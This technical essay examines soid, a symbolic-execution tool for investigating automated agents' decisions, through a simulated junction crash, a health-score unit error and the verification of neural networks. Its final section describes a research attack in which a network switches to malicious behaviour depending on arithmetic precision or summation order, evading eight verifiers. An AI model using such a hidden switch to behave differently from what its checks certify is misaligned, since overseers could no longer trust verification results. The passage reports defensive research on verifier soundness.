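The solver tests validity as before, by asserting the negation of the implication, here φ, ¬F, Π and ¬β together, and searching for a counterexample. A reimplementation should follow the paper's theorems here rather than its pseudocode, which negates the implication and then tests the negation for validity. Taken literally, that test would always fail, because inputs outside the scenario make the implication true and its negation false.

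### Two queries about the second crash

Take the scenario with no signal, a speed of 5 and a distance from 10 to 20 metres. The would-query "would the car always have moved?" asks whether the following can be true:

```
no signal,  v = 5,  10 ≤ d ≤ 20,  Π,  move is false
```

The answer is no, because the solver finds a counterexample at d = 12, where the controller needs more than 15 metres and waits. The logged distance was also 12 metres, so the counterexample shows that the car would have stayed where it was if the other driver had not been signalling.

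The might-query "would the car ever have moved?" replaces the last condition with `move is true`. The solver can satisfy this at d = 16, so the answer is yes. Without the signal, this car would have stayed out of the junction at 12 metres, but not at every distance in the range.

The strength of an answer depends on the type of query as well as on the yes or no.

| Query and answer | What the investigator has learned |
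|---|---|
| Would: yes | The agent does β in every scenario of the set |
| Would: no | There is one known scenario in which it does not do β |
| Might: yes | There is one known scenario in which it does β |
| Might: no | The agent does not do β in any scenario of the set |

The same question can take either form. The answer to "Would the car always have moved?" is no exactly when the answer to "Might the car have waited?" is yes, and an example in which the car waits proves both answers.

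Excluding the logged inputs made no difference to these two queries, because the log shows a right signal and the scenario has none. It matters when the scenario includes the real event. Suppose the investigator keeps the distance at 12 and the speed at 5, allows any signal, and asks whether the car might have moved. The solver could return the crash itself unless the logged inputs are excluded. Excluding them leaves only the other signals, and the car waits under each of those, so the answer is no.

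This protection is weak for a continuous quantity such as distance. If the investigator keeps the right signal, lets the distance range from 10 to 20 metres and asks whether the car might have moved, the solver could return a distance that differs from 12 only in the fifteenth decimal place. This scenario is technically different from the crash, but the investigator would learn nothing new from it. The investigator would have to exclude an interval around 12 to get a more informative example.

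### Choosing the next question

Each answer from soid adds to a set of proven facts that the investigator uses to choose the next query. Judson and colleagues compare this process to cross-examination, which they prefer to sending the agent a questionnaire.

After the two queries above, the investigator knows that without a signal the car waits at 12 metres and moves at 16. They could try 14 metres (it waits), then 15 (it waits) and 15.5 (it moves), and suspect a threshold at 15. They can confirm this with two would-queries, checking whether the car always waits from 10 to 15 metres and whether it always moves above 15 and up to 20. The solver proves both. Testing single distances can locate the threshold, but only the would-queries rule out exceptions elsewhere in the range, such as a narrow band around 18 metres where the car waits. Training can easily leave such exceptions in a large table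 of learned values.

The model for this loop was counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a standard way to prove that a program has a given property. CEGAR starts with a crude approximation that allows everything the program can do and some things it can't. For example, to prove that the junction controller never moves on a gap of 1.5 seconds or less, it could start with an approximation in which the car may move or wait at any time. The checker finds a counterexample in which the car moves on a gap of one second, but the real controller waits on such a gap, so the counterexample is spurious. CEGAR then refines the approximation by separating gaps of up to 1.5 seconds from longer ones. In the refined version the car always waits on the short gaps, which proves the property. The proof doesn't need the signal, because the property holds whatever the signal is, and CEGAR identified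 what was relevant without human help.

An investigator can't automate the work in this way, because they have no agreed property to prove and, Judson and colleagues assume, no computer can determine which scenarios are relevant to an incident. Unlike CEGAR, soid shouldn't need to check whether each counterexample is real, because Π is meant to describe the program itself and not an approximation of it.

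Judson and colleagues also suggest a closer parallel with CEGAR. Before the first query, the investigator knows nothing about the agent, so the starting approximation is the crudest possible, allowing any behaviour. Each answer then refines it. They call the idea purely theoretical for now, and the conference version leaves it out. They hope that CEGAR algorithms could eventually find patterns across several queries and suggest a revealing next question. This could help an investigator who has overlooked an important input, but the investigator would still have to judge whether the suggestion was relevant.

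### Proofs about nothing

A would-query can succeed because no execution fits the scenario. In logic, a claim about every member of an empty set is vacuously true, just as "all of her sisters are doctors" is true of a woman with no sisters. If φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π cannot be satisfied, the implication is valid whatever β is, so the solver will prove both that the car would have moved and that it would have waited.

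This can happen if the investigator means to loosen the signal but forgets, so the scenario still contains only the logged inputs. Excluding those inputs then leaves none to check. soid would return "yes" to the question of whether the car would have waited, and the investigator might conclude that the crash was a fluke.

A might-query can reveal that a scenario has no executions, because a yes answer requires an actual example. The investigator can ask whether the car might have moved and whether it might have waited. Every execution ends with `move` either true or false, so if both answers are no, the scenario has no executions. One extra query, asking for an execution with any decision, checks the same thing, and it makes sense to run it before relying on any proved "would".

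A less obvious risk is that soid's two tools can receive different copies of the scenario. KLEE-Float uses the scenario to limit its search, and Z3 uses it again to answer the query. Judson and colleagues provide a hook for passing the scenario from one to the other, but their own code does not use it. Instead, the user, or a program such as their graphical interface, supplies the constraints to KLEE-Float separately. If KLEE-Float's copy still contains a right signal from an earlier query while Z3's copy has no signal, every path in Π contradicts the scenario, and soid will prove anything. The scenario itself is not empty here, so the investigator would be adding false statements to the facts, not just empty ones.

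A partial mismatch is worse because the might-query may not reveal it. Suppose the scenario covers distances from 10 to 20 metres, but KLEE-Float received a range from 16 to 20. Π then contains only executions in which the car moves. The solver returns yes to "Would the car always have moved?", which is wrong because the car waits at 12 metres. If the investigator checks for vacuity by asking whether the car might have moved, the solver returns d = 16 and the check passes.

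In a stricter check that uses only the scenario and the path constraints, the investigator asks the solver for inputs that fit the scenario but satisfy none of the constraints. Here the solver would return something like d = 12, which the analysis never considered. If no such inputs exist, the paths cover the whole scenario. The theorems assume this coverage, but it takes little effort to confirm.

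### What the guarantee assumes

Even a query with no such slips is only as reliable as Π. The theorems assume that Π describes exactly what the program can do within a limited number of steps. If Π omits a possible execution, soid may wrongly prove that the agent would always, or never, have behaved in some way. If Π includes an execution that the program cannot perform, soid may return a false example. False examples are much easier to catch, because the investigator can run the program on the inputs soid returns, whereas a missing execution provides no inputs to test. A claim about every scenario therefore needs more scrutiny than a single example, although it is more impressive in court.

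The step limit can cause the analysis to miss executions. The program might loop for ever in an imagined scenario, so the investigator sets a period within which a decision would have been timely. Judson and colleagues hold the agent responsible if it fails to decide in that time, which is reasonable for a car because hesitating at a junction can also be dangerous. However, the investigator has to distinguish an agent that was too slow from an analysis that stopped too early. If the symbolic execution engine abandons a path and leaves it out of Π, a would-query covers only the paths that finished. The check for uncovered inputs will usually expose this gap, and the investigator can then raise the limit or report that the agent reached no decision.

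Calls to outside code cause more trouble. A driving program uses mathematical libraries and the operating system, and the symbolic execution engine may not have their source code. Imperial College London's *An Introduction to Dynamic Symbolic Execution* explains that KLEE can use such code because it runs any operation that does not depend on an unknown essentially as the original program would. This helps an investigation because the log fixes most of the inputs. But the call then runs on the investigator's computer. If the controller checks the time of day to decide whether to expect school traffic, the analysis could use the time in the laboratory instead of the time of the crash. The investigator needs to replace such a call with its logged result.

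A call to an outside function is harder to handle when one of its arguments is unknown. KLEE's documentation lists three policies for this. The strictest forbids outside calls, apart from a few such as printing. The default allows a call only if all its arguments are known. The most permissive allows any call but replaces unknown arguments with concrete values. Suppose the controller passes `d` to a compiled rounding function before it makes its comparison. Under the most permissive policy, the engine might set `d` to 17 and continue. The analysis would then cover only 17 metres, and could wrongly find that the car would always have moved, even though it waits at 12. These policies are from the main version of KLEE, so someone using KLEE-Float should check which one it applied. The surest remedy is to give the engine the rounding function's source code, or a simple replacement that rounds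 identically.

An outside function can also change the program's memory, so the engine needs a rule for what that memory contains after the call. In a GitHub discussion, KLEE's developers considered comparing the memory before and after a call and keeping the unchanged bytes as unknowns. One of them objected that the function may have written the same value that was already there. The byte would then have a definite value, and treating it as unknown "over-approximates things", meaning the analysis would include executions that could not happen. An investigator can detect such an execution by running soid's example on the real program, but it might also make a would-query fail when it should hold.

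soid also assumes that the program is deterministic. Some agents trained by trial and error keep making an occasional random choice so as to explore. Suppose the junction controller moved off on a short gap one time in a hundred. The investigator could treat the random number as another input. If its value is in the log, the factual query works as usual. If it is not, a might-query about the car moving at 12 metres with no signal would get a yes, because some value of the random number makes it move. The answer would be the same if the car moved 99 times in a hundred, and a court would surely want to know the difference. Judson and colleagues point to research on symbolic execution for programs with random choices as a possible extension.

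Finally, the environment stays fixed while the agent decides. Judson and colleagues chose this because they want to establish what the agent decided to try, not what happened as a result. The agent can still use old readings, as long as they are part of its internal state.

Assuming a frozen environment is harmless for the junction controller, which reads its inputs only once per decision. It would produce errors for a controller that measured the distance to the other car twice during one decision and moved only if the distance had increased. Both measurements would be equal in the analysis, which would therefore prove that the car never moves. But the log would show the car moving, so the factual query would fail and the investigator would notice the error. They could fix it by declaring the two measurements as separate inputs.

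## Two worked investigations: a simulated crash and a wrong health-risk score

Judson and colleagues tried soid on two incidents they staged. In one, a simulated car drives into another at a junction. In the other, a program gives a patient the wrong diabetes risk. They knew what had gone wrong in each case, so they could check soid's answers.

### A crash with three possible explanations

The crash happens in a driving simulator called Gym-Duckietown and resembles the toy controller's crash. A blue car, the agent under investigation, enters a junction while a red car is signalling right, and they collide when the red car goes straight. The blue car is at fault because it did not have right of way, but the degree of fault depends on why it moved.

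Judson and colleagues trained three cars, each with a different purpose that would fit this move. The "standard" car relies on the signal, the "impatient" car disregards the risk, and the "pathological" car looks for opportunities to crash without blatantly breaking traffic law, perhaps for insurance fraud. One could say of both the standard and the pathological car that moving off probably wouldn't cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

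The researchers therefore chose two questions about other circumstances and worked out what each kind of car should do.

| Car | Could a different signal have kept it waiting? | If it had arrived first and the red car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

The second question is about baiting. A car aiming to cause a crash might wait at an empty junction so that the other car pulls out in front of it.

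### How the cars learned to drive

All three cars run the same C program and differ only in their learned values. Judson and colleagues trained them with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that gives each action a in each situation s a score, Q(s, a). After every action, the training program adjusts the score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the car just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best score in the next situation, s′. The constant γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets the size of the adjustment. On the road, the program looks up the current situation and takes the action with the highest score. Once training stops, the scores are constants, so they can go into a formula like the toy controller's 1.5 and 3.

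The cars behave differently because their rewards differ. The impatient car loses nothing by crashing and gains 2,000 points for finishing its route. The pathological car gains 500 points for crashing and 50 for finishing. It also gains 10 for stopping at the entrance to an empty junction while other cars are waiting to enter. The standard car receives a heavy penalty for crashing, is rewarded for speed, and has no penalty for entering without right of way when it is safe.

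Neither the published papers nor Judson and colleagues' documentation for soid gives the size of the learned table. The reward functions refer to eight true-or-false features, such as whether the junction is empty and whether it is safe to enter, and they distinguish stopping from moving. If the table has a row for every combination of these features, it has 256 rows and 512 scores, which makes it much smaller than even a modest neural network. Ordinary code would then also handle much of the decision-making, because a programmer had to define "safe to enter" before the car could learn how to respond.

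### What soid found

Judson and colleagues ran each query ten times on a workstation and averaged the times.

| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Paths | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the car decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 4.2 |
| Would it always have moved, whatever the signal? | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 7.7–7.8 |
| Would it always have moved, whatever the signal and with the red car anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5? | No | Yes | No | 19 | 166–220 |
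| Would it always have moved, whatever the signal, with a third car nearby? | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | 16.5–16.7 |

The signal query separates the standard car from the other two. The signal can take three values, which probably accounts for the three paths. soid excludes the crash itself, so the "no" means the standard car would have waited under at least one of the two remaining signals.

The next query also lets the red car's position along one axis vary between 1.0 and 1.5 in the simulator's units. The log records this position as 1.376. The query distinguishes the impatient car, which always moves, from the pathological one. It was redundant for the standard car because the logged position is within the range, so any signal that kept the car waiting in the previous query is also a counterexample here.

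For the last query, the researchers placed a third car outside the junction, where it had no bearing on the decision. The number of paths stayed at three, but the time roughly doubled. Judson and colleagues attribute this to the extra values in every formula. A log from a busy street might contain dozens of road users, and a test with one extra car does not show how much longer a query would then take.

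The researchers also posed the last three queries in their opposite form, asking whether the car might ever have stayed put, and every answer reversed, as it should. The paper reports that the two forms took nearly the same time. That is true of the signal and third-car queries, whose times were within half a second of each other, but not of the free-position query. For the pathological car, that query took 166 seconds one way and 280 the other, and for the impatient car it took 220 and 139. Nearly all of this difference arose during symbolic execution, which should have involved the same work both times because the scenario and the decision variable were the same. The times for this query are therefore only a rough guide.

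### Why a range of positions takes so long

Freeing the position increased the number of paths about sixfold and the total time 20- to 30-fold. Judson and colleagues put the increase at about fifty times for symbolic execution and ten times for solving, and warn that this could seriously limit practical use.

Part of the reason is that there are more paths, since the run can now split wherever the code checks the red car's position. All three cars had 19 paths despite their different learned values, which suggests the splits come from the shared code that interprets the position.

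Each path also becomes harder to analyse. At every check, the symbolic execution engine calls a solver to determine which branches are possible, and the condition now contains floating-point arithmetic on an unknown. The solver can't simplify this as it would ordinary algebra, because it must reproduce the machine's rounding at each step. Solvers commonly translate each operation into a circuit of single bits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, so a simple circuit for multiplying two of them contains 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products, which it must then add up and round. A distance calculation needs several such operations, and every later check that uses the distance depends on all of them. The signal is simpler because it has only three possible values. Most of the added time goes into symbolic execution, because the engine calls the solver at every check but runs the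 investigator's query only once.

An investigator could instead test positions one at a time. Each test should take about as long as the factual query, so they could run about forty in three minutes. But if the program stores the position as a 64-bit number, there are more than two quadrillion possible values between 1.0 and 1.5. A proof that covers them all seems to me well worth three minutes. However, this experiment freed only one coordinate of one car, and a real investigator might want to free the positions, speeds and angles of several.

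### Reading the scenario behind a "no"

The position query returned the same answer for the standard and pathological cars, so that answer alone can't be evidence of baiting. The query was also much broader than the baiting question. It included right signals and positions close to the real one, any of which could have produced the "no".

The investigator has to look at the scenario soid returns. If the blue car waits while the red car is short of an empty junction and not signalling a turn, the behaviour fits baiting. If the red car is directly in the blue car's path, waiting is ordinary caution. In the first case, a narrower would-query could test whether the blue car always waits when the red car is anywhere short of the junction with no turn signal, which would be closer to the question in the researchers' original plan.

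Even a "yes" to the narrower query would not show that a car is pathological, because a very cautious car might wait there too. The pathological car looks suspicious because it also pulls out in front of a car that is not signalling, so it does the opposite of what a safe driver would do, waiting when the way is clear and moving when it is not.

A software fault could produce the same pattern. If a programmer accidentally reversed the test for an empty junction after training, a car that had learned to drive safely would hold back when the junction was empty and enter when it was occupied. Judson and colleagues leave open how the law should treat apparent intent that comes from a fault when the owner's records show no wish to cause harm. In their experiment, the reward function would show that the developer intended the crashes, because it awards 500 points for each one. An investigator who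 suspects baiting should therefore also ask for the training records. With a model of how other drivers respond, the investigator could also measure how much each decision raised the chance of a crash.

### A health score in the wrong units

For the other incident, Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree to classify people's risk of diabetes, using the Pima Indians dataset, a well-known set of medical records. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of tests, each comparing one input with a threshold. The team's C code first calculates the person's body mass index (BMI), weight divided by height squared, and then passes it to the tree with seven other values. The calculation assumes kilograms and metres, but the weight and height it receives are in pounds and inches.

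The logged weight is 249.973, or about 250 pounds. If the person is 70 inches tall, their true BMI is 113.4 kg / (1.778 m)², or about 35.9. The program calculates 250 / 70² and gets 0.051. This error makes BMI about 703 times too small, whatever the person's size. Here, it led the tree to return low risk when it should have returned high risk.

Judson and colleagues posed two queries:

| Query | Answer | Paths | Seconds |
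|---|---|---|---|
| Did the program return low risk? | Yes | 1 | 0.8 |
| With a different weight, might it have returned high risk? | Yes | 2 | 4.0 |

The query took only four seconds, even though the weight is a floating-point number and the researchers placed no limits on it. It produced two paths, compared with 19 for the red car's position. The amount of computation needed to let a number vary seems to depend less on how many values it can take than on how much of the program uses it.

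soid's formula starts from the raw weight and height, so it includes the BMI calculation where the error occurs. An analyst who examined only the tree would see it receive a BMI of 0.051 and correctly follow the branch for low values. A common way to explain such a model is to look for a small change in its inputs that would reverse the result. That method might show that the person would have been high risk with a higher BMI, which is true but doesn't reveal that the BMI was miscalculated.

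### Was the unit error the cause?

Judson and colleagues claim their two queries show that the weight was a cause of the classification and that the missing conversion contributed to it. I think only the first claim holds, and only in the sense that some other weight would have changed the result. The second doesn't follow, because the might-query would also return "yes" for a program with no unit error. Many people whom a correct program rates as low risk would be high risk at some greater weight.

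The weight that the solver returns is more revealing than its "yes". Suppose the person is 70 inches tall and the tree requires a BMI above 30. The program would then need a weight of more than 30 × 70² = 147,000 pounds, or about 67 tonnes, and an investigator who saw that number would suspect the units. The solver might also return infinity, which is a valid floating-point value but not a possible weight.

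An investigator would do better to consider only realistic weights, using a would-query to check whether the program would have returned low risk at every weight from 80 to 700 pounds. If so, the person could not have been heavy enough to be rated high risk, which is strange for a test that uses BMI.

A query about the BMI itself would be even stronger. The investigator could ask whether the calculated value is below 1 for every weight from 80 to 700 pounds and every height from 50 to 80 inches. The largest possible value is 700 / 50² = 0.28, so the proof succeeds. No living adult has a BMI below 1, so the program miscalculates BMI for everyone in those ranges, not just this patient.

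The investigator can test whether the unit error changed this patient's result by converting the logged weight and height to metric units and rerunning the program with everything else unchanged. If the program now returns high risk, the units made the difference. This test requires no solver, but someone has to suspect the units first, and nothing in the formula marks 249.973 as pounds. An engineer who happened to see a BMI of 0.051 in a log would probably have found the fault sooner than someone running these queries.

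None of these tests determines who made the mistake. Either the program should have converted the data or the people supplying it should have used metric units, and an investigator would have to check the documentation to find out which.

### How far the evidence goes

Judson and colleagues trained the cars, knew the three candidate purposes and wrote down the expected answers to questions designed to tell them apart. The crash study is therefore good evidence that soid can answer such questions correctly, but much weaker evidence that an investigator could uncover a purpose nobody had suggested. The three cars were also unusually distinct. A commercial car's reward function might penalise crashes slightly too little, so that the car behaves like the standard car at most junctions and like the impatient one at a few. An investigator who asked two questions about one junction could easily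 miss this.

Both incidents were simulated, and the papers report no trial with lawyers or regulators, although the graphical interface is meant for them. They also report no blind test, in which someone tries to identify a car's purpose without knowing how its developers trained it. Such a test would be easy to arrange, because the interface in Judson and colleagues' 2024 paper offers five driving programs, including a "defensive" one that does not crash in this scenario, and an organiser could hide their names.

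The 2024 paper reports the same crash with the same timings as the earlier work, so it is not an independent replication. Other researchers can rerun the scenario using a command in the soid documentation. The documentation also shows that KLEE-Float relies on version 3.4 of the LLVM compiler tools, which dates from 2014, so an investigator may have to adapt modern driving software before analysing it.

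Judson and colleagues also describe a more complicated crash, which they did not test. A pedestrian crosses against the signal, hidden from an automated car by a truck. A computer that manages the junction mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and warns the car. The car's own sensors later identify the pedestrian correctly, but too late to avoid a collision. The researchers would ask whether the warning made the car brake, and whether a correct warning would have made it brake harder. If both answers were yes, that would suggest the junction computer was responsible, because the car would have braked as if for a cyclist, who moves faster and clears the road sooner. If both were no, that would suggest the car was responsible, because the mistaken warning made little difference to its decisions.

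An investigator could answer both questions using the car's code and logs. But to find out why the junction computer mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, they would have to analyse its image recognition software, which would probably be a neural network. Judson and colleagues leave support for neural networks to future work.

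## Including a neural network in the formula

The learned parts of the agents so far went into the formula as constants, but a neural network takes more work to include. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by trained numbers called weights, adds up the products and another trained number called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs the larger of its input and zero.

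Suppose the car at the junction used a network with two ReLU units instead of its thresholds. The inputs are the other car's distance, x1, and its speed, x2, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 - 0.5)
score = h1 - 2*h2
move if score > 0
```

The first unit, h1, measures how far the distance exceeds the speed. The second, h2, activates above half speed and counts against moving. In the log, x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.6, so h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 0.1. The score was 0.1, and the car moved.

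### Layers as equations, units as cases

The investigator puts this network into a formula by naming each ReLU unit's input and writing the unit's output as a function of that input.

```
p1 = x1 - x2
p2 = x2 - 0.5
(p1 >= 0 and h1 = p1)  or  (p1 < 0 and h1 = 0)
(p2 >= 0 and h2 = p2)  or  (p2 < 0 and h2 = 0)
score = h1 - 2*h2
```

The weighted sums become linear equations because the weights are known constants, and solvers are fast at linear equations. Each ReLU unit becomes a choice between two cases. An active unit passes its input on unchanged, and an inactive one outputs zero. If we fix the case for every unit, the whole network reduces to one linear expression. Two units give four patterns:

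| h1 | h2 | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x1 − 3·x2 + 1 | move if x1 > 3·x2 − 1 |
| active | inactive | x1 − x2 | move if x1 > x2 |
| inactive | active | 1 − 2·x2 | wait |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | wait |

This table is like the junction controller's table of paths, but with a pattern of active units instead of a path constraint. The logged inputs fall in the first row, where 0.9 − 1.8 + 1 again gives 0.1.

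A network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n activation patterns. A small network of 300 units can have about 2 × 10^90, too many for any solver to check one at a time.

### How the scenario and the bounds remove cases

The logged inputs rule out many patterns. If the investigator holds x2 at 0.6, then p2 is 0.1 and the second unit is active in every scenario, which eliminates half of the table.

In the would-query "would the car always have moved, for x1 from 0.5 to 1?", the first unit's input runs from −0.1 to 0.4, so the unit could be active or inactive, and the solver has to consider both cases. It finds a counterexample at x1 = 0.7, where h1 is 0.1, the score is −0.1 and the car waits. If the investigator narrows the range to 0.85 to 1, the first unit's input is always at least 0.25. Both units are active throughout, and the score is x1 − 0.8, which never falls below 0.05. This proves that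 the car always moves over this range, and the solver doesn't have to consider separate cases.

Verifiers (programs that prove properties of networks) identify the undecided units by bound propagation. They start from the range of each input and calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer. These bounds are sometimes enough to answer a query even if a unit is still undecided. For example, an investigator might ask whether the car would always have waited with x1 anywhere from 0.5 to 0.75. The first unit may be active or inactive, but its output is at most 0.15, so the score is at most 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05 and the car always waits.

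Simple ranges can be too loose because they don't account for units sharing the same inputs. Suppose the car moved if the score, h1 + 2·h2, exceeded 0.33. With x1 at 0.9 and x2 from 0.5 to 0.6, h1 is at least 0.3 and h2 is at least 0. These ranges guarantee a score of only 0.3, which is too low to prove that the car moves. However, h1 is smallest when x2 is 0.6 and h2 is smallest when x2 is 0.5, so they can't both be at their minimum. A better verifier carries forward the expressions 0.9 − x2 for h1 and x2 − 0.5 for h2 instead of their ranges. The score is then x2 − 0.1, which is never below 0.4, so the car always moves.

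No single linear expression describes an undecided unit exactly, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. For instance, when p1 is between −0.1 and 0.4, h1 never exceeds 0.8·p1 + 0.08. This line is exact at both ends of the range but 0.08 too high at p1 = 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer.

If the final bound is too loose to answer the query, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. It picks an undecided unit, splits it into its two cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. It drops any case in which the bounds prove the property and splits the others again. In the worst case it still goes through an exponential number of patterns, and the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. But a single bound can eliminate many patterns at once. If the verifier has fixed 10 of 300 units and the bounds prove the property, it has eliminated 2^290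 patterns.

### What current verifiers can handle

Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks, in 2017. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Reluplex first lets a unit's input and output violate the ReLU function, then repairs these violations one by one, and splits a unit into cases only if the repairs keep failing. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units.

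The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The winner, α,β-CROWN, took about two seconds for many of them. It combines bound propagation on a graphics chip with branch-and-bound, and adjusts the slopes of the enclosing lines to make the bounds as tight as possible.

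α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94 per cent) in the competition's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. To see how much simpler methods could do, one of the organisers entered SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds but never splits a unit. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. Running without a graphics chip may account for part of the gap, but the results suggest that proofs depend on splitting much more than counterexamples do.

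These are α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Task | Trained parameters | Time limit per query | Proved | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | up to 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
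| Sorting images into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGG16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 queries about the largest network, some of which let only a single pixel vary, but it failed on more than a third of those about the transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. No tool proved anything about the traffic sign networks, which round their weights and signals to plus or minus one. The designers of some benchmarks also left out easy queries, so an investigator can't use the success rates to estimate how likely an answer is for a typical question.

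If a query times out, the investigator has to report it as unanswered, because failing to find a counterexample in the time allowed does not prove that none exists.

Verifiers also make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. As with soid, false proofs are harder to catch than other errors. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not solve. This could be a real advance, but the benchmark's designers had removed most of the queries with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may fail to expose an unsound verifier, meaning one that reports proofs of false statements.

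One remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Marabou 2.0 (2024), a descendant of Reluplex, can do this for some queries. It was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, so the results don't show how its speed compares with theirs. Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers provide proofs, an investigator would be wise to run an important query on two verifiers built by different teams.

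### Networks inside a program

Verifiers normally check a network by itself, but an agent also has code that prepares the network's inputs and acts on its output. The fault may be in that code rather than in the network, as with the health score in the wrong units.

Judson and colleagues suggest extending soid to deep networks with symbolic execution designed for neural networks or with SMT-based verifiers such as Reluplex and Marabou.

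*Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) translates a network into an ordinary program with a branch for each ReLU unit. There are too many paths to explore them all, so the method follows the path taken by one recorded input, along which the output is a linear expression. The coefficients indicate which inputs mattered most. In the two-unit network, the logged inputs give x1 − 3·x2 + 1, where x1 is the other car's distance and x2 is its speed, so the score was three times as sensitive to speed as to distance. With the distance at 0.9, the car would have waited if the scaled speed had been 0.634 instead of 0.6. This expression holds only while both units stay active, so it can't support a would-query about a range that includes inputs with a different activation pattern.

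The second way would keep the network out of the symbolic execution. The engine would treat the network's score as an unknown and collect the path constraints of the code before and after the call. The investigator would then add constraints that tie the score to the network's inputs, and pass everything to a solver that handles ReLU units well. But soid's formula uses the machine's floating-point numbers, whereas most network verifiers reason about real numbers. Somebody would have to show that rounding can't change the answer when a value passes from one to the other.

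In *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (2021), Christakis and colleagues linked a program analyser to a neural network analyser so that each could use the other's results. For example, the program analyser works out which inputs the code could send to the network, and the network analyser returns the range of possible outputs. They tested this on 26 variants of a simple driving problem. Both analysers use approximations that may include behaviour the real system can't produce, so a proof may fail even when the system is safe.

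An investigator could instead write the whole network out as C code and run an ordinary software verifier on it, which would preserve the exact floating-point arithmetic. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, using eight leading verifiers on 912 pieces of network code, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent and a wrong one on 3 per cent, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. KLEE was not one of the eight, so this is only indirect evidence about soid. But it suggests that an investigator currently has to choose between modelling the machine's arithmetic exactly and verifying a network of useful size.

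### What the encoding assumes about the network

All these methods require access to the trained weights, which must stay fixed. Each product in a layer is then a constant times an unknown, whereas changing weights would make it a product of two unknowns, which is much harder for a solver to handle. The methods can therefore analyze an agent that keeps learning while it drives only if it saved its weights at the critical moment. They cannot analyze a model whose weights are inaccessible on another company's server.

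The verifier also has to support every operation in the network. ReLU units and the filters in ordinary image networks cause few problems, but support for other operations varies. Bright, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, accepted only ReLU activations.

Several benchmark designers changed their networks to suit the verifiers. The transformer benchmark uses networks with very few layers and replaces a normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. These networks classified only about 60 per cent of images correctly. For a database benchmark, the designers retrained a tree of several small networks as one large network, because verifiers could not easily handle the step that chooses between the small networks. An investigator can't make such changes, because a proof about a modified network may not hold for the one involved in the crash.

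The input ranges must also describe situations that people can understand. A court can understand which traffic situations "distance from 0.85 to 1" covers, but usually not which ones a range of brightness for a single pixel covers.

Finally, a proof over real numbers assumes that the machine's arithmetic is close enough to exact that rounding never changes the decision.

### When the deployed network computes something else

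Rounding can break even simple properties. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, its output always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.0000029. Adding 1 to the larger input takes the denominator just past 16, where the available numbers lie twice as far apart, and the denominator rounds up by enough to lower the result. A verifier that works with real numbers could therefore correctly prove that SoftSign never falls, even though its output can fall on the car's computer.

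The drop here is tiny, and in most networks such errors would matter only when two options are nearly tied. But someone can design a network in which rounding has a much larger effect. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built a unit that calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot represent 2^24 + 1 exactly, so the result is 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct 1. They added this unit to a network that classifies handwritten digits and used its output to switch the network between normal and malicious behaviour. The network classified 98.11 per cent of the test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

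Other versions of the attack detect the order in which the machine adds numbers. With one of them, the same network on the same graphics chip scored 0.11 per cent when it read digits one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it read them in batches of ten.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks in ten configurations, all of which missed the precision attack and the hardest of the order attacks. Most of these tools account carefully for rounding in their own calculations, but they bound the network's exact output rather than the output the deployed machine produces. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't help, because it only describes the exact network more accurately. The paper also discusses two earlier attacks from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors inside the verifier, and Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between verification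 and deployment.

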